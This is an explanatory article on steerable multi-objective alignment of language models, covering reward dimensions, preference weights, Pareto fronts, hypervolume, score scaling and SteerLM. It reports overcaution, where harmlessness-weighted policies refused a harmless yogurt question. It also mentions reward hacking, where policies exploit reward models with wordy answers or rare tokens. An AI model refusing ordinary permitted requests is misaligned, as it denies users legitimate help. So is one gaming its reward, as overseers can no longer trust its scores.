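# Language models steerable between competing preferences at inference: methods, measurement and fit to users

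## Reward dimensions, preference weights and the Pareto front

A large language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its parameters, the numbers it learned in training, determine how probable each next token is. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response. After the first training on web text, developers adjust the policy so that people will prefer its answers, but people prefer answers for several reasons, and these compete. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (Tsoi and Dönmez, 2026) gives two examples: adding detail may help the reader but costs brevity, and a model that takes every possible precaution may be of less use.

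A steerable policy is a language model, or a small set of trained parts, that lets someone change the balance between competing preferences at inference (while the model is in use) without retraining. Research on such policies goes by several names, including multi-objective alignment, steerable pluralism and controllability. *One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses "alignment" only for training toward one fixed preference, and "controllability" when a model's behavior changes systematically with the preference a user specifies.

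### One request, two users

In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) trained a steerable model with 7 billion parameters and asked it which animals one can hunt for fun, using three different weightings of helpfulness and harmlessness. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model listed deer, ducks, rabbits, elk, bear and several others. With the weight split evenly, it gave a similar list and added advice about local laws, licenses and equipment. With all the weight on harmlessness, it declined to answer.

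A hunter planning a trip wants the plain list, while someone who runs a homework service for young children might well want the refusal. If a developer pools both groups' judgments and trains one model on the average, the model may give the middle answer, which the hunter finds padded and the homework service's operator finds reckless, or it may give the answer the larger group prefers. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives an example in which 60% of annotators prefer direct answers and 40% prefer nuanced caveats, and training on the average pushes the model toward directness. How far it pushes the model depends on the details of the training.

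### Reward models and the reference model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard procedure, known as RLHF, in three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then ask people to choose the better of two responses to the same prompt, and fit a reward model to those choices. A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. Finally, developers train the model from the first step, now called the policy, to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

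Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model of choice. It sets the probability that a judge prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ at

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y_1)-r(y_2))}},$$

where $r$ is the score. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of about 1.39 means an 80% chance. Only the difference counts: adding ten to every score leaves all the predictions as they were.

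Training for a high score and nothing else goes wrong, because the reward model only approximates what people want and a strong optimizer exploits its errors. Lambert's examples include wordy, confident answers that score well without helping anyone more, and rare tokens that a policy repeats because they happen to raise the score. So developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is normally the model they had before this last step:

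$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is a response drawn from the new policy $\pi$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over both. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It can be estimated by drawing responses from the new policy and averaging the log-probability that the new policy gives each one minus the log-probability that the reference model gives it. The result is zero if the two models assign identical probabilities, and large when the new policy favors responses that the reference model would almost never produce. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the KL penalty applies, so a large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to the reference model it started from. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still use this penalty as of 2026.

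The same formula shows what happens to a minority. The policy that maximizes it multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales so that the total is one. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, worked out the consequence for a divided population. If 80% prefer one response and 20% the other, the Bradley–Terry scores differ by the logarithm of 4, or 1.39. With $\beta = 0.1$ the odds become $4^{10}$, roughly a million to one. If the reference model found both responses equally likely, the trained policy produces the majority's choice 99.9999% of the time. Run the 60/40 split through the same arithmetic and the majority's answer comes out about 98% of the time. (These figures describe the exact optimum, which real training only approaches.)

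Some disagreement is noise, and siding with the majority can filter it out. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagree 37% of the time in HH-RLHF, a widely used set of comparisons, and concede that much of this is probably random. But the hunter and the homework service do not disagree at random. Slocum and colleagues propose a modified penalty that can restore variety by making the policy return each answer in proportion to its support. The policy still has no information about who is asking, so a user in the 20% gets the preferred answer about one time in five.

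### The reward vector and the weighted sum

Steerable methods keep the qualities apart instead of averaging them into one score. Each quality becomes a reward dimension, usually with its own reward model, and a response receives a list of scores called a reward vector, $\mathbf{r}(x,y) = (r_1, \dots, r_M)$ for $M$ dimensions. A user's priorities become preference weights, $\mathbf{w} = (w_1, \dots, w_M)$, which are non-negative numbers that sum to one. Multiply each score by its preference weight, add the products, and the vector turns back into a single number, the weighted sum $\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{r}$ (the literature also calls this linear scalarization). Training can then go on as before. In slightly rearranged form, the objective that Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, set out is

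$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{r}(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The only change from ordinary RLHF is that $\mathbf{w}$ now appears in the formula, and different users can put different numbers there.

This example compares three policies using invented average scores out of ten. Policy A answers the hunting question with the plain list, B adds the legal advice, and C declines.

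| Policy | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Weighted sum at 0.5/0.5 | Weighted sum at 0.8/0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 5.0 | 6.8 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| C | 2 | 8 | 5.0 | 3.2 |

Equal preference weights select B, and weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness select A. In general, the weights select A when the weight on helpfulness is above two thirds, C when it is below one third, and B in between.

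A preference weight therefore works as an exchange rate. At 0.8/0.2, one point of helpfulness is worth four points of harmlessness; the weights do not request an answer that is "80% helpful". The results also need not change smoothly with the weights. In this example, raising the helpfulness weight from 0.4 to 0.6 changes nothing, while raising it from 0.6 to 0.7 raises helpfulness by two points and lowers harmlessness by four. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) warn engineers about this in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, using the example of a power plant where doubling the reward for electricity does not simply double the output.

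The KL penalty can also reverse the ranking produced by the preference weights. Suppose A's divergence from the reference model is 12 and B's is 2. With $\beta = 0.1$ and preference weights of 0.8/0.2, A's total falls to 6.8 − 1.2 = 5.6 and B's to 6.0 − 0.2 = 5.8, so B ranks higher. Halving $\beta$ puts A ahead again, 6.2 to 5.9.

### The Pareto front

Without preference weights, we can't say whether A or B is better, because A is more helpful and B is less harmful. But some comparisons don't need weights. If a policy D scores (5,5), B is better on both dimensions, so no user who cares about these two qualities has a reason to choose D. Hayes and colleagues define this generally, saying that one policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every dimension and strictly better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates, which in this example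 are A, B and C. Moving along the front always means giving up some of one quality to get more of another.

If every preference weight is positive, the policy with the highest weighted sum must lie on the front, since any policy that dominated it would have a higher sum. This guarantee can fail when a weight is zero. With all the weight on helpfulness, for example, a policy at (8,1) ties with A despite scoring one point lower on harmlessness. A front can also contain trade-offs that no preference weights select, which is one motive for methods based on constraints or minimum levels.

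Nobody can inspect the true front of a real language model. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rewarded soups* that better data, a better starting model or a better algorithm could push it outward, so a front only has meaning relative to a training procedure. Researchers instead plot an empirical front, made of the average scores that one method reached at a handful of settings. Evenly spaced settings do not produce evenly spaced points. In the example, raising the preference weight on helpfulness from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 yields C at the first four settings, B at the next three and A at the last four.

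### Hypervolume, span and reversal

Researchers mostly use the hypervolume to compare whole fronts. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) defines it as the volume of the region that a set of score vectors dominates, down to a fixed reference point. With two dimensions and a reference point of (0,0), it is the total area covered by rectangles drawn from (0,0) to each policy's scores, counting overlaps once. The highest rectangle is C's for helpfulness between 0 and 2 (height 8, area 16), B's between 2 and 6 (height 6, area 24) and A's between 6 and 8 (height 2, area 4), so the hypervolume is 44. Adding D changes nothing, because B's rectangle already contains D's. Removing B leaves 28, so B contributes 16.

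The hypervolume depends heavily on the reference point. If the reference point is (2,2), the rectangles of A and C have zero area, and B alone contributes the total of 16. Lee and colleagues placed their reference point just below the worst score that any compared method received on each dimension, which at least treats the methods alike. Rame and colleagues instead measured the area between the curve and an ideal point, so a lower number is better in their results.

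A high hypervolume also does not prove that a model can be steered. Policy B alone, with no settings to adjust, has a hypervolume of 36, which is more than A and C have together. Two other measures can show whether a model is steerable. One is the span of a dimension, which is the difference between its highest and lowest average scores as its preference weight varies. A steerable policy that moves between A, B and C has a span of 8 − 2 = 6 on both helpfulness and harmlessness, whereas B alone has a span of zero on each.

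A reversal is a case in which raising a dimension's preference weight lowers its average score. Suppose a steerable policy behaves like B at weights of 0.5/0.5, and a user who wants more help changes them to 0.8/0.2. If the policy now scores (5,7), helpfulness has dropped from 6 to 5. With two dimensions and positive preference weights, picking the highest weighted sum from a fixed list cannot cause a reversal. Reversals in practice have other causes, such as training that stopped short of the optimum, the KL penalty, or an evaluation that uses a different reward model from the one used in training.

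### One training run for each setting

The direct way to cover the front, called multi-objective RLHF, is to choose a list of preference weights and run RLHF on the weighted sum of rewards once for each entry. At inference, the user gets the model whose training weights are closest to their own preference weights. Because each model was trained for the trade-off it serves, many authors treat this as the standard for methods that use less compute to match.

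Lee and colleagues ran this method for two reward dimensions with preference weights in steps of 0.1, which took eleven runs and 101.94 hours on an A100 graphics processor, or a little over nine hours per run. The same steps give 66 settings for three dimensions, 286 for four and 1,001 for five. At nine hours each, 1,001 runs would take about a year of continuous computing on one A100, even for a model that is small by current standards.

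A coarser list of settings would require fewer training runs, but Rame and colleagues argue that the list has to be fine because a small change in preference can mean a large change in the best policy. Storage is a smaller problem than training, since Tsoi and Dönmez trained only an adapter for each setting, a small set of parameters added to a frozen base model that takes up little space. Each setting still needs its own training run, and Zhou and colleagues describe these runs as expensive and unstable, especially when the dimensions conflict.

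Training a separate policy for each set of preference weights does not always produce the balance a user might expect. He and colleagues separately trained nine policies on a toy task in which a fisherman divides time between catching fish and gathering wood, with weights from 0.1/0.9 to 0.9/0.1. One of the two rewards dominated the results, which did not follow the requested proportions. This is a fault only if the weights were meant as proportions. If they are exchange rates between the rewards, such results can occur because a weighted sum nearly always selects one end of the front when the front is a straight line.

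### An older idea from reinforcement learning

Lee and colleagues trace this vocabulary to work on multi-objective decision processes from 1982, long before it was applied to language models. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) shows why a planner might want a whole set of policies. In its example, a public transport system should keep journeys short and pollution low, and it pays for its pollution with credits whose price changes constantly. Making a new plan every day may be infeasible, so the planner can instead compute a set of policies in advance that includes the best one for any given price, and choose among them when the price is known. The situation is the same for a steerable language model, with the user's preference in place of the price.

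Some researchers in that field doubted that the extra machinery was necessary. Roijers and colleagues cite the reward hypothesis of Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, which holds that maximizing one scalar reward can express everything we mean by goals. They respond mostly on practical grounds. Someone has to fix the formula for that reward before training, and people find it much harder to weigh hypothetical trade-offs than to choose among actual alternatives. Hayes and colleagues add that an engineer ends up fixing the formula by guessing at the reward, training, looking at the behavior and guessing again. The people who will live with the trade-off never see the options, and if they change their minds, training has to start over.

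The same field also produced the main way to avoid a separate training run for each setting, which is to give a single policy the preference weights as an input. Lee and colleagues trace the idea in that field to as early as 2011. For language models, the trade-off can now be introduced in three places.

- **The prompt.** Lee and colleagues put a line such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" before the user's question, and train one model to act on it.
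- **The parameters.** Rame and colleagues train one model per reward dimension and average their parameters in the proportions the user requests. Other methods build the preference weights into an adapter.
- **The choice of each token.** Several models, each trained for one dimension, propose probabilities for the next token, and the preference weights determine how to mix them. This needs no further training, but every model has to run at every step of the answer.

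## Choosing and scaling the reward dimensions

Someone has to decide which qualities get a reward dimension and how to score them before a model can be steered between them through the prompt, the parameters or the choice of tokens. Researchers often take the dimensions and the scoring from public datasets and ready-made reward models, so a few early decisions about what to rate strongly influence what users can adjust later.

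### HelpSteer: attributes rated by people

If annotators only pick the better of two answers, nobody learns why they picked it, and a model trained on their choices can learn to write longer answers regardless of content. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HelpSteer*, tried to fix this by splitting helpfulness into parts. Their team at the chip company NVIDIA had about 200 annotators in the United States rate 37,120 responses from 0 to 4 on five attributes:

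- helpfulness, the overall verdict
- correctness, meaning all the relevant facts and no errors
- coherence, meaning clear and consistent expression
- complexity, meaning how much expertise someone would need to write the response
- verbosity, meaning the amount of detail

The five attributes overlap. Helpfulness had a correlation of 0.85 with correctness, 0.63 with coherence, and about 0.25 with both complexity and verbosity. Together, the other four attributes accounted for 73% of the variation in helpfulness.

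Wang and colleagues call their list "not exhaustive". It has no safety attribute because they treat safety as a separate goal. They also left out humor and creativity, which volunteers had rated in the earlier Open Assistant dataset, because jokes are useless in text classification and may be harmful in a formal business setting. In the Open Assistant ratings, humor correlated at −0.10 with overall quality, but that is an average over all requests and so is weak evidence about users who want jokes.

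The successor dataset, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), has the same five attributes and much stricter quality control. At least three people rated each response. Wang and colleagues kept the three ratings that agreed most, then dropped about 10% of the samples because their helpfulness ratings still differed by more than two points. Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.47 to 0.79, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while agreement on coherence and complexity only reached 0.43. This filtering suits a developer who wants one clean reward model. It suits a steerable policy less well because, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, some of the disagreement comes from individual preferences, which the policy is supposed to serve. They also removed prompts that were not in English or contained code, since the annotators were not qualified to judge them.

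### UltraFeedback: attributes rated by GPT-4

In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) replaced the annotators with GPT-4. It rated 255,864 responses from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness (whether the content is accurate), honesty (whether the response admits uncertainty where it should) and helpfulness. To keep the ratings consistent, the researchers gave GPT-4 a written description of every score, showed it four responses to the same prompt together, and required a reason for each rating.

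As a check, three students compared 400 pairs of responses. GPT-4 agreed with a student 59.7% of the time on average, slightly more often than the students agreed with each other. Guessing would give 33%, because ties were allowed. This is decent evidence that GPT-4 can pick the better response, but it doesn't show that the honesty score measures honesty rather than general quality.

Cui and colleagues deliberately left safety conversations out of UltraFeedback. The dataset also has no attribute for length, and they warn that AI raters can favor long answers and certain styles. Any such bias ends up in the four scores, where a user can't reduce it.

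### Harmlessness and humor classifiers

Harmlessness and humor scores usually come from separate models. Lee and colleagues scored helpfulness and harmlessness with two small reward models, each trained on the matching half of HH-RLHF, and humor with a classifier that labels text as humorous or not. They note that the humor score is higher for brief, casual replies than for long explanations. A user who asks for more humor may therefore just get a shorter answer.

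The harmlessness score has a worse problem, because it at least partly rewards refusal, even on ordinary questions. With most of the preference weight on harmlessness, policies trained on HH-RLHF refused to answer "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The reward model used in training gave such refusals a high score, while a different harmlessness model penalized them. Lee and colleagues did not see this problem on BeaverTails, a dataset of harmful prompts for which refusing is the right response.

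### When two dimensions need a trade-off

A setting is useful only where two qualities compete. If the most correct answers are also the most helpful, one well-trained model can serve everybody, and choosing between correctness and helpfulness would be what Tsoi and Dönmez call a "false choice". They tested whether developers can predict if two qualities will compete, using two measurements that need few resources.

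The preference-pair conflict rate is the fraction of response pairs in the training data, among those with a clear winner on both dimensions, where the two winners differ. It builds on *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (2025), which also excludes tied pairs. The other measurement, the reference-model score correlation, uses the reference model's own answers to a set of prompts. A reward model scores each answer on both dimensions, and the correlation between the two sets of scores shows whether good answers on one dimension tend to be good on the other.

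Tsoi and Dönmez paired helpfulness with seven other dimensions from HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. They trained toward both higher and lower verbosity, which makes eight cases. For each case, they trained adapters for a 7-billion-parameter model at five or six preference weights, using a method that learns directly from pairs of responses. They then compared the adapted models with the reference model on 400 new prompts, using scores from the reward model ArmoRM.

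| Dimension paired with helpfulness | Score correlation | Conflict rate | Settings where both improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer: correctness | 0.981 | 0.027 | all |
| HelpSteer: coherence | 0.911 | 0.067 | all |
| HelpSteer: complexity | 0.095 | 0.202 | 2 of 5 |
| HelpSteer: more verbosity | −0.162 | 0.226 | only at 0.9 on helpfulness |
| HelpSteer: less verbosity | 0.162 | 0.774 | none |
| UltraFeedback: honesty | 0.854 | 0.181 | none |
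| UltraFeedback: instruction-following | 0.879 | 0.164 | none |
| UltraFeedback: truthfulness | 0.810 | 0.192 | none |

The predictions did well on HelpSteer. With a preference weight of 0.1 on helpfulness and 0.9 on correctness, helpfulness rose from 0.621 to 0.702 and correctness from 0.636 to 0.706. Putting more weight on helpfulness made the answers less helpful, with the score falling to 0.668 at a weight of 0.8. This suggests that a control for balancing the two would be both unnecessary and confusing.

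The results for concision were very different. At a helpfulness weight of 0.1, the average answer had 41 words and scored 0.573 on helpfulness, below the reference model's score. At a weight of 0.8, it had 217 words and scored 0.696. A user could reasonably prefer the short answers or the longer, higher-scoring ones.

The two measurements gave different results for concision, though. The conflict rate was high because HelpSteer's annotators tended to find more detailed answers more helpful, yet among the reference model's own answers the shorter ones scored slightly better. (The rates for more and less verbosity add up to one, since reversing the preferred direction turns every agreement into a conflict.) The conflict rate was the better predictor here. It is also sometimes unclear whether helpfulness improved. For complexity, average helpfulness was above the reference model's at all five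 settings, but Tsoi and Dönmez count only two as improvements, presumably because the other gains were too small to distinguish from noise.

They also retrained the second reward model on conflicting pairs alone and on agreeing pairs alone. When they trained for concision using only pairs in which the shorter response was also the more helpful one, helpfulness improved at every setting they tried. Training on conflicting pairs nearly produced a trade-off for UltraFeedback's instruction-following. The subsets differed in size and content, so this is only weak evidence that conflict in the data causes the trade-off.

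Lee and colleagues similarly measured how often two reward models ranked a pair of the starting model's responses in the same order, where chance is 50%. Agreement was 26% for harmlessness and helpfulness and 36% to 38% for humor and helpfulness, so improving one usually worsens the other. Agreement was about 44% for two reward models that scored summaries for quality and for faithfulness to the original post, which left little room for steering. When they replaced the quality model with another, their steerable policy gave nearly identical summaries at every setting, and even separately trained models differed only slightly. This makes sense because one response can often do well on two dimensions that are nearly unrelated.

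Conflict rates from different papers are hard to compare. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) reports rates of 58–80% for HelpSteer and 29–44% for UltraFeedback, far above most rates in the table. It counts a pair as conflicting if any two dimensions disagree, and it covers only pairs that its method selected for labeling, which tend to conflict.

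### How length and repetition distorted the scores

All three UltraFeedback pairs had high correlations and low conflict rates, and the second dimension in each pair got worse at every setting. Truthfulness, for example, fell from 0.602 in the reference model to between 0.419 and 0.507.

The length and repetition of the answers may explain this. The reference model's answers averaged 234 words, while the trained models' averaged between about 600 and 970, and about 90% or more of the trained models' answers contained a repeated 4-gram (a run of four words or tokens). Tsoi and Dönmez had used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token and can get stuck in loops. So they generated the answers again from the same trained models, with a penalty on repeated tokens and a ban on repeating any 4-gram.

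| Average change after repetition control | Helpfulness | Second dimension | Words | Answers with a repeated 4-gram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer models | −0.001 | −0.008 | −49% | −70 points |
| UltraFeedback models | +0.137 | +0.125 | −59% | −63 points |

Compared with the reference model under the same repetition control, the models trained for honesty and for instruction-following now scored higher on both dimensions at every setting, as expected from the measurements, although the gains in honesty were below 0.02. The models trained for truthfulness still scored lower on it than the reference model (0.543 to 0.574, against 0.595), while their helpfulness scores were about 0.1 higher. Length may still partly explain these results, since they wrote more than twice as many words as the reference model.

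Most of the original conflict therefore came from how the models generated text, and a developer who looked only at the first set of scores would have built a control for a trade-off that mostly wasn't there. Because ArmoRM scored both versions, the experiment can't show whether the new answers are better or whether ArmoRM just gives long, repetitive text lower scores. Repetition alone doesn't explain the change in scores, because most of the HelpSteer models repeated themselves nearly as often and their scores barely moved. Tsoi and Dönmez suspect that GPT-4's ratings follow length more closely than the human ratings do, and that HelpSteer benefits from having a separate attribute for verbosity.

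Their advice is to read the conflict rate and the correlation together, and then check the length and repetition of the output and try another decoding setting. This rests on one training run per model, one 7-billion-parameter base model per dataset, and no human judges. (They also tested ways to reach settings between the trained ones.)

### Why equal preference weights can be unequal

Scores on the chosen dimensions need a common scale. Suppose that, across the answers a model might give to a prompt, helpfulness scores have a standard deviation of 3 and harmlessness scores have a standard deviation of 1. If a user sets both preference weights to 0.5, a typical difference in helpfulness moves the weighted sum by 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and a typical difference in harmlessness moves it by 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so helpfulness has 75% of the influence despite the equal weights.

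To see this in general, write each score as its average plus its standard deviation $s_k$ times a standardized score $z_k$, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Then

$$\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{r} = \text{constant} + \sum_k w_k s_k z_k .$$

The constant is the same for every answer and can't affect their ranking. What counts is $w_k s_k$, and the effective influence of dimension $k$ is its share of the total, $w_k s_k / \sum_j w_j s_j$. Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues (2026), in *Swiss-Knife*, prove a version of this result. In the example, a user who wanted equal influence would have to set the preference weights to 0.25 and 0.75, which nobody would guess. (If we measured influence by variance instead, and the two scores were uncorrelated, helpfulness would have 90%.)

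These spreads often don't indicate importance. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the score difference between two responses more than doubles when agreement among judges rises from 80% to 95%. A quality that people judge consistently therefore tends to get a wide range of scores and more influence, even if users care about it less.

Karmakar and colleagues measured how much the spread of each reward's scores affects its influence in a system that generates seven candidate continuations at each step and scores them for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty. The typical standard deviations were 0.0050, 0.0035 and 0.0008, respectively. With equal preference weights, they calculated influences of 52%, 39% and 9%. When they turned scaling off, judged honesty fell by 0.246 and quality by 0.196 on a scale from 0 to 1, while safety hardly changed, which is the order the calculation predicts. The test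 also removed scaling elsewhere in the system, which may have caused some of the decline.

### Standardization and ranks

The usual remedy is to standardize the scores on each dimension across a batch of responses, by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Every dimension then has the same spread, so differences in scale no longer distort the effect of the preference weights.

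Standardizing each reward before adding them together preserves differences that can be lost when the rewards are added first. GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm, samples a group of responses to one prompt and standardizes their rewards within the group. Developers using several rewards have commonly added them up before this step. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two responses and two rewards that are each 0 or 1. If one response scores 0 on both rewards and the other scores a total of 1, the standardized values are −0.71 and 0.71. The values are the same if the other response scores a total of 2, so success on both dimensions produces the same training signal as success on one. Standardizing each reward before adding gives −1.41 and 1.41 in the second case. Liu and colleagues then standardize the result again over the whole batch, so that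 the training signal does not grow with the number of rewards.

Standardization discards information too. If seven answers to a cooking question are all harmless and their scores differ by a hundredth of a point, dividing by their standard deviation makes these differences count as much as the difference between a safe and a dangerous answer to another prompt. Subtracting the average also removes the overall level, so the best of seven dangerous answers scores well.

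Sometimes an engineer chose the relative sizes of the reward components on purpose. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) centers each component separately but divides them all by one shared number, which preserves their ratios. This helps only if the original ratios were meaningful. The averages and standard deviations also shift as the policy learns, so the same score can mean different things early and late in training. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026), which combines yes-or-no checks with continuous scores, avoids this by computing the scaling once on the reference model and freezing it.

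Another option is to replace scores with ranks. Suppose three responses score 1, 2 and 9, and another three score 1, 8 and 9. Standardizing turns the first set into −0.69, −0.46 and 1.15, and the second into −1.15, 0.46 and 0.69. Ranking from 0 to 1 turns both into 0, 0.5 and 1. Ranks aren't affected by outliers or by any stretching of the scale, but they discard the size of every gap, so they don't show whether the middle response was closer to the best or the worst.

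Lee and colleagues use a softened rank that keeps part of this information. For each response, they average a function of its score differences from the others in the batch:

$$\tilde r_j = \frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{i\neq j} \frac{1}{1+e^{-\tau(r_j-r_i)}} .$$

Here $B$ is the number of responses and $\tau$ sets the sharpness. A very large $\tau$ gives ordinary ranks, and a small one gives roughly the original score minus the batch average. The method uses these transformed scores only to choose which preference weights to train on, and still trains the policy on the raw weighted sum. Rescaling each reward by its minimum and maximum worked about as well, but requires knowing those limits in advance.

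Putting rewards on a common scale still doesn't guarantee that the model will follow the requested weights. Liu and colleagues found that when one objective is much easier than the others, a model often maximizes the easy one whatever the weights are. Even with scaling, Karmakar and colleagues found only a weak, statistically insignificant correlation (0.21) between the requested weight and the resulting quality.

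### What each extra dimension costs

Some qualities that users might care about add almost nothing as separate reward dimensions. In HelpSteer2, correctness had a correlation of 0.943 with helpfulness, and coherence averaged 3.64 out of 4, which left little room for improvement. Near-duplicate dimensions also distort the balance between preferences. If a user weights helpfulness, correctness and concision equally, and the scores are on a common scale, nearly two thirds of the influence goes to helpfulness and correctness, which are practically one quality.

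Each added dimension also creates more work. Five dimensions make 10 pairs to check for conflicts, and ten make 45. Even with three dimensions, Lee and colleagues tested only 13 settings and Karmakar and colleagues seven, rather than the full grid of 66. Lee and colleagues also say that more dimensions make it harder to choose which preference weights to train on. A policy with many dimensions may therefore behave badly at untested settings.

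Users also can't tell from labels such as "humor" and "harmlessness" that the first mostly shortens answers and the second can block a question about yogurt. People can learn what two controls do by trying a few positions, but this becomes hard with ten controls, several of which overlap, because the effect of each depends on where the others are set. Language models can now propose new dimensions from preference data, which makes long lists easy to produce, but how many dimensions people's preferences need is an empirical question. A developer can at least drop dimensions that duplicate another or hardly change the output, and describe the rest by what they do to an answer. For example, "shorter and more casual" is a better label for that humor score than "humor".

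## Supervised training on responses labeled with their scores

Once every response has a score on each reward dimension, a developer can add the scores to the training text and train the model to produce each response from its prompt and scores. The model learns how answers labeled "humor 9" differ from answers labeled "humor 0". At inference the user supplies the scores, and the model writes the kind of answer that had those scores in training.

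This is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to predict example responses token by token, with one extra input. For a prompt $x$, a response $y$ and labels $v$, training minimizes

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, v, y_{<t})\Big],$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the part of the response before token $t$. Bad responses are useful here because their labels mark them as bad, while plain fine-tuning would teach the model to imitate them. The method also avoids the cost and instability of reinforcement learning.

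The idea is older than today's chat models. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, trace it through CTRL, a 2019 model that learned to follow codes taken from metadata such as web addresses, and through a 2023 experiment that marked pretraining text as good or bad. In their example, a model trained on both Wikipedia and Reddit has to guess from the preceding words which one it is continuing, and a few Reddit-like sentences can tip it into Reddit's style. A label identifies the source, so the model doesn't have to guess. Their own model has 844 possible labels and receives them through a separate channel that the text can't alter. The methods below instead put the labels in the prompt, next to the user's text.

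### SteerLM

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, set out a procedure with four steps.

1. Train an attribute prediction model. Dong and colleagues took seven attributes from the Open Assistant dataset (quality, helpfulness, creativity, humor, toxicity, violence and inappropriateness) and converted the ratings to whole numbers from 0 to 9. They then trained a language model to read a prompt and a response and write out labels such as "quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9".
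2. Label the data. The prediction model labeled about 349,000 conversations from HH-RLHF, which had no such ratings, and relabeled Open Assistant itself. Relabeling evens out the differences between strict and lenient raters.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model to produce each response from its prompt and labels.
4. Sample and train again. The researchers collected the label combinations in the data that had a quality of 9, generated new responses under them, and scored these with the prediction model. In the second round of training, each response was paired with the scores it had actually received.

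When GPT-4 graded answers to 80 questions, a 43-billion-parameter SteerLM model earned 104.2% of ChatGPT 3.5's total score, a strong result for 2023. Twelve human volunteers also tended to prefer the SteerLM model, although the confidence intervals overlapped. Its answers were about 60% longer than ChatGPT's, which probably raised its score from GPT-4.

Dong and colleagues also added the parts of their method one at a time. Fine-tuning on Open Assistant without labels scored 79.7% of ChatGPT's total, and adding the human labels raised this to 96.2%. Later, replacing the human labels with predicted ones added 4.6 points, and the final round of training on sampled responses added half a point. Most of the benefit therefore came from labeling which examples were good, which would help even if nobody changed a setting.

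The evidence for steering was weaker. On 100 prompts designed to provoke bad behavior, raising the requested toxicity from 0 to 9 increased the average measured toxicity from 0.063 to 0.104, on a scale from 0 to 1. Measured toxicity rose with each intermediate setting, but the total increase was small. For humor, Dong and colleagues show responses to two prompts. When asked for a joke, the model told one at humor 9 and answered that it didn't know any at 6 or below. When asked for a good way to spend a day, it listed activities at low settings, added a reminder to brush your teeth at 6, and answered "By spending it with you, of course!" at 9.

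A model that has learned what toxic answers look like will also write them on request. Dong and colleagues think this could be useful for game characters and safety testing, and suggest that developers let ordinary users control only some of the attributes.

### What SteerLM 2.0 changed

SteerLM's training never penalizes a response for missing the requested scores. In the third step, the model only learns to predict existing responses. In the fourth, it generates its own, but a response that was requested at quality 9 and scored 5 is labeled 5 and used for training. The model can therefore get better at predicting text while making little use of some of the labels.

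In the HelpSteer2 paper, Wang and colleagues proposed SteerLM 2.0 to fix this. They start from the distribution that a perfectly obedient model would have. By Bayes' rule, the probability of response $y$ given prompt $x$ and requested attributes $a$ is

$$P(y \mid a, x) \propto P(a \mid x, y)\,P(y \mid x).$$

The reward model provides the factor $P(a \mid x,y)$, the probability that the response has the requested attributes. The factor $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability that an ordinary fine-tuned model writes the response.

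Suppose a model has three possible answers to a question. It writes the long one 60% of the time, the medium one 30% and the short one 10%, and the reward model gives them a 5%, 40% and 80% chance of having a verbosity of 1. Multiplying the two probabilities for each answer gives 0.03, 0.12 and 0.08. After rescaling these to sum to 1, a user who asks for verbosity 1 should get the long answer 13% of the time, the medium one 52% and the short one 35%.

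To train toward this target, Wang and colleagues drew ten responses per prompt from the current model. They compared each response's share of the probability under the target with its share under the model, then made responses with too small a share more likely and those with too large a share less likely. If the model still wrote the long answer 40% of the time, training would lower that percentage.

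The factor $P(y \mid x)$ also keeps strange text unlikely, which may matter in practice. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) reports that its own version of the original SteerLM moved far from the starting model and had very high perplexity, a measure of how improbable text is. That version differed from Dong and colleagues' in several ways, so the problem may not be general.

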